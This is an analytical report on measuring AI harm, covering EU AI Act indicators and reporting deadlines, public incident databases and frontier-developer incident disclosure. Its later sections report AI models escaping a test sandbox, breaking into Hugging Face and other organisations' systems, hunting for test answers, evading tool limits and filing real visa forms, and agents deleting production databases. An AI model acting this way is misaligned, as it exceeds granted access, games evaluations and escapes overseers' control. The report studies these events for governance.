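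The OECD wants governments to use such surveys to anticipate public resistance, which it identified as a possible challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed. It sees services that people already support as a lower-risk place to start, where agencies can build credibility before expanding AI into more sensitive areas. The risk it has in mind seems to be mostly public rejection, but an AI system that drafts letters about benefits could be popular and still be frequently wrong.

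The six questions do have one advantage over "do you trust AI?", because their answers are predictions that somebody can check. An agency can count data breaches, compare its costs before and after, and measure error rates for different groups of people.

### What the Commission planned to count

The European Commission wrote in its chapter on monitoring that one could call the law a success if consumers and businesses appreciated the AI systems built under it. It added that AI made in Europe would involve no violations of fundamental rights and no physical injuries. It then proposed a list of ten indicators, which it called provisional.

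| Objective | Indicator | Better if | What else could improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe and respects rights | Serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights | Lower | Less use of AI, or less reporting |
| Investment and innovation | Six measures, including AI investment and the share of companies using AI | Higher | Enthusiasm for AI, safe or unsafe |
| Governance and enforcement | Recalls and withdrawals of AI systems | Lower | Fewer inspectors |
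| Single market | Level of trust in AI | Higher | Advertising, or a year without scandals |
| Single market | National laws that would fragment the market | Lower | A country dropping a justified ban |

Trust is only one of the ten indicators here. For safety, the Commission chose incidents instead of trust, reported twice a year for each field of use. It wanted them given as a total, as a share of the applications deployed, and as a share of the citizens concerned.

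The denominators are also flawed. Dividing by "applications deployed" gives a tool that screens three job candidates a year the same weight as one that screens three million. "Citizens concerned" is closer to a measure of exposure, but it could mean all citizens or only the people the systems are used on. The resulting incident rates could differ a thousandfold for a system used on few people.

The enforcement indicator treats fewer recalls as better, which is the wrong way round, at least in the early years. A regulator that recalls nothing gets a perfect score, whether the products are safe or nobody has inspected them. Fewer recalls would suggest safer products if the number of inspections had stayed constant. Recalls are a meaningful measure of enforcement only when reported with the number of inspections and the share that found a problem.

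For trust, the plan does not specify a survey question, a type of AI or a target level. A higher figure always counts as better, even for a system that people already trust too much.

### When the indicators disagree

Suppose that the EU applies this plan to hiring software, and that a serious incident means unlawful discrimination against an applicant. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | On the Commission's reading |
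|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 200 | 500 | |
| Applicants screened | 2 million | 10 million | |
| Serious incidents | 40 | 80 | Worse |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 20 | 16 | Better |
| Incidents per million applicants | 20 | 8 | Better |
| Systems recalled | 2 | 10 | Worse |
| Companies using the software | 10% | 25% | Better |
| People who trust AI | 45% | 41% | Worse |

The three safety figures conflict because use has grown faster than harm. Each applicant's risk of discrimination has fallen by more than half, but the number of people discriminated against has doubled. A job seeker cares most about the rate per applicant, while an equality body that must handle the complaints needs the total. The rate per system is useful to hardly anyone. The European Commission did not propose weights for combining the figures, so a minister could choose whichever looked best.

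Trust may have fallen because newspapers covered the ten recalls. If so, good enforcement has worsened two indicators at once. Something similar seems to have happened in Britain, where the government began publishing detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories in an attempt to be more trustworthy. Laux and colleagues, citing O'Neill, note that the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. An authority that has to improve both its incident records and its trust score has a reason not to publicise the records.

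The plan is weakest when all the indicators agree. Suppose that in a third year the authority loses half its inspectors. Companies report 30 incidents and recall no systems, newspapers cover other subjects, trust rises to 50%, and more companies buy the software. Every indicator has improved, so an evaluator with only these figures would call it the best year of the three, though discrimination may have become more common. To find out whether it had, the authority would need a source that doesn't depend on companies' reports, such as audits of a random sample of systems.

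None of the indicators includes an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Comparing incidents before and after the law is also difficult, because the legal duty to report them begins at the same time as the rules being evaluated. In the first years of data, some of the change in recorded incidents will probably come from the new reporting duty rather than from a change in harm.

### Is trustworthiness the same as acceptable risk?

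Laux and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the 2021 draft, especially of its consequences for AI in public services. They argue that the Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The draft bans practices whose risks are "unacceptable" and requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce the dangers until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Before selling a high-risk system, developers must also complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, which the Commission describes as a way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. In effect, a system counts as trustworthy once someone has judged its risks acceptable, and for many high-risk systems the developer makes that judgment.

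Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement as well as technical knowledge. Two engineers may agree that a system wrongly flags one welfare claimant in a hundred for fraud and still disagree about whether that is tolerable. The draft Act gives claimants no defined role in that decision. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* in The Regulatory Review reports that Laux and colleagues would consider putting laypeople on the boards that assess risk.

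It is also unclear whether accepting risk leads to trust or trust leads to accepting risk, and Laux and colleagues cite evidence for both. If people accept a risk because they trust the regulator, the AI Act can work only once people trust the Act. If they trust a technology because they already accept its risks, trust depends on how AI turns out in practice and how people feel about it generally. In either case, a label on the product may do little. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and found that none of the relevant empirical studies had EU citizens as participants. The Commission therefore had little direct evidence for its prediction that its rules would build trust.

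Finally, they argue that an institution has to maintain trustworthiness over time through repeated checks and accountability, so nobody can certify it permanently before a sale. Trust and trustworthiness can diverge afterwards. In a Japanese experiment they describe, a larger share of people trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care when they were assured that a human remained involved in the decision. A developer could therefore gain trust by appointing a human supervisor who has no effect on decisions.

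The criticism about conflation applies less to the Commission's monitoring plan than to the draft law. The plan measures incidents, recalls and trust separately, and doesn't count the risks that developers have judged acceptable. But it doesn't measure the gap between trust and trustworthiness, which is what Laux and colleagues fear most. An evaluator would have to look for that gap by comparing the trust score with the incident rate. This comparison would be crude because the trust score covers AI in general, while the incident rate covers high-risk systems.

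The charge holds up better against the final Act. Article 9 still requires that someone judge the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider, the company that develops or markets the system, still carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act does more to require continued checks than the criticism might suggest, since Article 72 obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. But the stated purpose is to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements, and one of those is the provider's own judgement of acceptable risk. A provider that accepted too much risk at the start could therefore monitor its system as required and still find it compliant throughout.

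Medical device regulation suggests how such judgements can go wrong. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the draft's requirement that developers reduce risk "as far as possible", wording the EU already used for medical devices. The Commission had interpreted that wording for devices as excluding economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analyses in a separate document. The seemingly strict rule had made manufacturers' paperwork less honest. The final AI Act requires risk reduction as far as is technically feasible, which is more workable, but outsiders still need to see how the developer decided what was enough.

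### Justifying trust without measuring it

Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't have to persuade anyone. Hardly any of the lift's passengers could test its brake. They rely on an inspector, who relies on a standard, and their trust is reasonable if that arrangement works. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as a similar division of labour, in which people rely on what others know. High-risk systems carry the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms with EU law. Buyers can rely on the marking instead of checking the system themselves because human regulators oversee the process behind it. On this view, risk-based rules give people good grounds for trust, and people decide for themselves whether to trust.

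This reply is close to O'Neill's position, and it answers the part of the criticism about public feeling. But its defenders should also accept that if the Act's job is to make trust reasonable, a trust survey can't show whether the Act has succeeded. An authority should instead measure whether the marking is reliable, which it could do by re-testing a random sample of marked systems and comparing how often marked systems cause serious incidents.

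The mark's weakness is that it depends on who assesses the product. When developers assess their own products, buyers must rely on the developer's word and the chance of a later inspection. Outside assessors help, but Laux and colleagues point out that the draft let developers choose and pay them, which gives assessors a reason to please their clients.

### When incident reports fall due

Article 73 of the Act would supply most of the data for the Commission's safety indicator. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its high-risk system caused the event or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement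 or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. National authorities pass every report to the Commission.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

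The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind providers of *high-risk* systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is in the postponed part. The best reading is that the duty to report exists but nobody yet owes a report, and that the first can fall due on 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't state this outright, but the amended Article 72 fits it, since the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. (Developers of general-purpose models report under separate rules.)

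Even then, the reports will cover only some of the systems in use. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2030. Hiring software that a company first sells in November 2027 and leaves largely unchanged may never produce a report. Evaluators therefore won't have incident figures for such systems, which would have made a useful comparison group for judging the law.

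The total will have other gaps. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while deaths and injuries fall under the separate rules on devices. Providers directly supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, report to it instead of to national authorities. Someone will have to combine these records without counting an incident twice. Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 requires providers to tell authorities how many people their systems were used on. The EU's public database of high-risk systems could help count applications, but the number of people exposed, which would be a better denominator, has no obvious source.

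### What the Commission must review

The 2021 plan included an evaluation five years after the law began to apply. Article 112 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, sets an earlier timetable, but the postponement has made that timetable awkward.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products; first Commission report on supervision and on the Act's lists of uses |
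| 2 August 2029 | First public report evaluating the Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement |

The 2028 report will have at most eight months of incident data on stand-alone systems and none on AI in regulated products. The 2029 report will have 20 months of data on stand-alone systems and 12 months on AI in regulated products. That is probably enough to describe how reporting works but too little to show a trend in harm.

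The Act's review provisions do not include the 2021 indicators. Article 112 directs the Commission's attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they have imposed, the technical standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market. Most of these fall under the activities of regulators, the first of Coglianese's levels. The list includes neither trust nor incidents, although the Commission must consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights if it proposes to amend the law.

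The Commission can still use its old indicators, but it now has a stronger legal basis for measuring incidents than for measuring trust. Article 73 gives it a legal source of incident data, and Article 112 lets it request more from national authorities. The Act's provisions on monitoring and review do not require an annual survey of trust. Until December 2027, the most regular figures on misuse may come from Article 74, which requires national authorities to report each year on any prohibited practices that occurred and what they did about them. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have included tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.

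## Public incident databases: counts without exposure

Providers of high-risk AI systems don't have to report serious incidents under the EU AI Act until December 2027. For now, most public counts of AI harm come from news stories, which two organisations collect on a large scale. Human editors have run the AI Incident Database since 2020, and the OECD uses language models to update its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor every day. Both databases are growing fast, but neither records how much people use AI, so their totals can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

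### How editors fill the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document to the AI Incident Database. The editors call each document a report and attach it to an incident, their own short record of a single event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to involve a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI. It also requires at least one adequate source. If a document describes only a risk, the editors file it as an "issue", their word for a hazard. They don't investigate, so an incident in the database is a published allegation.

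Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors can record an incident when a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but they usually don't when a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The count therefore usually leaves out harm that a built-in safeguard prevented.

Editors search the existing records before adding an incident, to avoid duplicates. They file a second article, a lawsuit or a recall under the incident it concerns. Repeated failures are harder to handle. In late 2022, when the editors expected generative AI to make their curve of incidents "vertical", the AI Incident Database introduced the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can file a repeat as a variant or give it a new incident number,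 and they can treat a whole campaign of fake videos as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes structural ambiguities in deciding how to index events.

The threshold for harm is low, and each incident adds one to the total regardless of severity. Incidents added between May and July 2026 include an Arizona college's name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at their ceremony, and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

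### How language models fill the OECD monitor

The OECD's process, set out in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, has five steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and tags those that concern AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
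3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from leading outlets and writes a summary, including the country, the type of harm and its severity.
5. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. For more severe cases, the paper adds the terms "serious incident" and "disaster" for actual harm and "serious hazard" for potential harm.

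The phrase "could plausibly lead to" covers far more than near misses. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classed 11 of 17 entries dated 4 and 5 December 2026 as hazards. They included a warning to Congress from Bill Gates, a warning of human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Tesla's plan to offer autonomous driving worldwide by 2027. A public warning can therefore raise the total even when nothing has gone wrong.

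The models are also inconsistent in separating incidents from hazards. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated photographs. The OECD monitor lists the case as an incident, although he lost nothing. In Argentina, police raided the home of a teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack. The monitor lists that case as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody was harmed.

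The OECD's grouping of articles into events sometimes splits one event and sometimes merges unrelated ones. One fall in the price of Bitcoin in December 2026 appears twice, while a single entry from September combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of a trial or an official inquiry a year later could therefore count as a new incident.

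### The latest totals

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. Until 2022, there were fewer than 100 a year. TechRound, a British business site, reports another count of the same database, with 346 incidents for 2025. Both counts could have been correct when they were made, since the editors keep adding incidents to past years.

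Counting incidents by date of entry instead gives a more recent figure. According to their quarterly summaries, the editors added 466 incidents, numbered 1153 to 1618, between August 2025 and July 2026. Many of those events happened earlier.

Excluding hazards, the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. That average would give about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The OECD searches more languages and adds incidents without waiting for an editor, so the gap reflects differences in how the two databases collect incidents more than it reflects how many incidents occur.

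Including hazards, the monitor held about 14,650 entries in early May 2026, 17,050 in mid-September and 19,660 in early December. It grew by about 17 entries a day over the summer and 33 a day in the autumn. A real rise in harm could explain some of that growth, but so could more speeches about AI or older events that the OECD added late.

The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction to the raw total, but the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people are exposed to AI. A month with many product launches would lower the share without making anyone safer.

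### A rising count and a falling rate

Three things multiply together to produce the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Only harm per use measures how dangerous AI is. The AI Incident Database's count of incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming the database recorded the same share of harms in both years, harm per use fell if use grew by more than 55% and rose if it grew by less.

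Good figures for growth in AI use are scarce. The legal-technology firm HaystackID cites the AI Index as finding that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. If those years were 2023 to 2025 and adoption rose steadily from zero, an average of 26.5% of people would have been users during 2024 and 44.2% during 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% |
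| Average share of people using generative AI | 26.5% | 44.2% | +67% |
| Incidents per percentage point of users | 8.8 | 8.2 | −7% |

The count rises by more than half, and the rate falls slightly, but the fall depends heavily on the assumption about adoption. If people had adopted AI faster at first, reaching 20% by the end of 2023 and 40% by the end of 2024, average use would have grown by only 55% and the rate wouldn't have changed. If each user also used AI twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, the rate per use would have fallen by more than half.

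Changes in reporting matter just as much. Under the table's steady adoption, the same counts of 233 and 362 incidents would mean that harm per user fell by 22% if journalists and editors caught a share of harms one-fifth larger in 2025 than the year before. If they caught a share one-fifth smaller, the same counts would mean that it rose by 17%.

The number of generative AI users is also the wrong denominator for much of the database. It has little to do with incidents involving robotaxis or facial recognition. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports that incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023. The victim of a deepfake scam may never have used AI, so a better measure of exposure to these scams would be the number of fraudulent adverts or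 calls that reach people.

A survey of business leaders in the same AI Index chapter at least has a fixed denominator, the number of organisations asked. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by 55%. But among those reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, and managers can report only the incidents they know about. Still, it shows a much less dramatic change than the database does, and it's hard to say which is closer to the truth.

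### How reporting changes the count

Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. His own searches have also changed the count.

In the spring of 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists several that were two or three years old, such as a fake video from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić. That summer, reports of fake election videos led him to search back through Kosovo's local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what he chose to research and don't measure how often harm occurs.

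Late discoveries like these also raise the totals for earlier years, so the 55% increase from 2024 to 2025 may change. The OECD classified events with older machine-learning methods before November 2024 and has been relabelling those entries with language models. Until it finishes, any trend across that date will partly reflect the difference between the two classifiers.

The share of harms recorded can also fall. The hundredth voice-cloning scam is less newsworthy than the first, and Atherton worries about present harms becoming "part of the background noise". The database held slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022 and had reached number 1618 by July 2026. That roughly fourfold increase falls short of the vertical curve the editors expected in 2022, even though generative AI came into everyday use during those years. AI may have become much safer per use, but it seems at least as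 likely that journalists and a small group of editors can handle only so many stories.

### Which harms go missing

Atherton calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI, and only some of that reporting reaches the database. According to the editors' guide, wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented. A country may have no incidents in the database because it has no journalists covering AI. Harms inside private organisations or in routine office work are also more likely to go unrecorded.

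The press also covers some AI risks more than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares this coverage across countries and political leanings. News outlets in the sample gave a lot of space to socioeconomic and environmental risks and much less to risks from human-computer interaction, such as relying too heavily on a system. The mix of risks also differed significantly between countries. If a regulator ranked dangers by the number of articles, the ranking would partly reflect editors' interests.

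This makes trends by type of harm hard to interpret. When researchers used a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, they found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The fall in discrimination reports could mean that systems became fairer or that reporters moved on to deepfakes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups its own entries into 14 themes and describes the changes as shifts in media coverage.

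Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases have gone unrecorded by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list has 300 cases, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The second list includes a fifth of the cases on the first, so it probably includes about a fifth of all cases, which would make the true total about 1,000. This method would give too low a total for the two AI incident databases because both depend on the press. A story that interests one newspaper tends to interest others, so the databases overlap more than independent lists would.

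### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, even without a denominator. In two incidents added in the summer of 2026, scammers reportedly sent Florida families AI-generated images of their missing dogs and asked for money for vet's bills. Few designers of safety tests would have thought of this scam. Two records are enough to warn pet owners and the police, even though nobody knows how common it is.

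The databases can also show that a known failure has happened again. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly failed to detect glass and crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter too. Even without a crash rate, the city can ask both companies to test their robots on glass.

Software agents show the same pattern. Incidents added between February and April 2026 include a Claude Code agent and a Cursor agent that reportedly deleted the production databases of two different companies, and a Google tool that reportedly wiped a user's entire drive. If a developer announces that it has fixed this problem, one later incident with the same product and cause would be good evidence against the claim. A year without one would be much weaker evidence for it, because failures might have gone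 unreported.

### What it would take to calculate a rate

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD is building a way for people to submit incidents directly using the framework, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. That would reduce the dependence on news and make counts from different countries easier to compare. But it would improve only the numerator of an incident rate, because a form filled in after an accident can't record the occasions on which nothing happened.

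The denominator would have to come mostly from developers, who know how many conversations their chatbots hold and how many tasks their agents carry out. To be useful, the figures would need to count the situations in which a given harm could occur. For deleted databases, that is the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files, and the total number of users would be of little use. Four deletions in ten thousand such sessions would be alarming, while four in a billion might be a lower rate than that of human engineers. Even then, company usage figures can't supply a denominator for the more than one-third of incidents since 2023 that involve an unknown developer, often because a scam video carries no trace of the tool that made it.

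Developers also hold records that could show how much the press misses. A post by the AI Incident Database calls them "incident analogues": user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. The writer believes that AI products are broadly getting safer and calls incident reporting the best way to support that claim, but incident reports can't support it without usage data. Complaints that help a safety team could also help a claimant's lawyer, and the post acknowledges that product liability may make companies less willing to collect incidents.

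Public-health methods could help while this data is missing. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) proposed common data fields and "nowcasting", or estimating current harm from incomplete and delayed records. Health agencies do something similar with flu, but they can check their estimates against laboratory tests and hospital admissions. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be regular surveys of victims and the reports that some laws now require from developers, though these reports cover only the most serious events. Robotaxis are the main exception, because operators have to report crashes and the vehicles' mileage is known.

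## Serious incident reports from frontier AI developers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. News-based databases can only record such an event once somebody makes it public. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, can search their own records of what a model did. The EU and California now require them to report the worst events, but most of what the public knows so far comes from reports that companies chose to publish.

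### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find the limits of their ability, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the sandbox, shared what they learned on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Without being told to, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

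Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had logged more than 17,000 events and suspected a frontier developer, but it couldn't identify the model, according to *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part on 21 July. It also informed the European Commission's AI Office. A full technical report followed in August, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

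### Whether EU law required a report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Articles 72 and 73 separately cover high-risk systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, depending on what harm results and whether the model is on the market.

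The harms covered by the Act's definition are death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the breach arguably caused none of these. But the Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and a break-in at another company is plainly a cybersecurity breach.

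The market requirement is harder to settle, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. This exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved alongside the internal model, which strengthens the case that the rules apply.

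A future incident could easily involve only an unreleased model and no obvious breach. The agents' takeover of the German wiki already comes close in terms of harm, since nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable damage. The Next Web notes that the EU rules set no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. OpenAI filed a report anyway. Whether the EU records such a case therefore depends partly on the company's lawyers and goodwill, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of incidents.

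### What the EU and California require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires incident reports in fewer circumstances than the EU AI Act but sets firmer deadlines. The EU Act requires companies to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, also accept fixed deadlines.

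| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident", as defined above | A "critical safety incident": certain events that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
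| Recipient | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
| Published | Article 55 requires no publication | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied California's definition to the Hugging Face case. Three of its four categories require actual harm, which at the top end means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category is deception. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but it's doubtful that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*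 reports that California officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event points to catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from the beginning of 2027, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours but essentially the same definition.

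Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the legal threshold for a critical safety incident. California's first yearly summary could therefore report zero such incidents, even though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during the period it covers. That count would be correct under the law but badly misleading as a safety indicator.

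### Asking the companies for a total

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had turned to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

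In November, the Commission asked the companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a spokesperson's account of the questions, which covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

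So the regulator meant to receive incident reports had to ask two companies how many incidents there had been. Their answers may not be comparable, because the companies may count incidents differently. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, plus a few more in other evaluations. The Hugging Face case could count as one incident, because the models escaped from one test, or as at least five, because they got into several organisations' systems or accounts. Anthropic has reported four break-ins by Claude models, all in evaluations that the same partner built, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. An engineer might count these as one incident because they share a cause, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered would probably count them separately.

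The Commission could avoid much of this by stating in its question what to count. For example, it could ask at how many outside organisations a model entered a system without permission, and in how many separate test runs this happened.

### Reports that nobody had to file

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of smaller misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

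- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the White House and each agency involved, and judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

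Little of this seems likely to meet either legal definition. The public knows about it because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

Surveyed trust has the same defect, since news that a model filed visa applications by mistake is unlikely to increase trust in it. A government that judged developers by either public trust or the raw number of incidents they disclose would reward silence. Replacing trust with incident counts doesn't solve this problem unless someone also measures how hard each company looks for incidents.

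Regulators can at least reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly. The Commission's template for reporting serious incidents states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and frankly. Heavy-handed rules could discourage candour. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure.

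### Auditors by the end of the year

The US government has mostly relied on agreements. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Developers had already signed a non-binding White House accord on AI in September. On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

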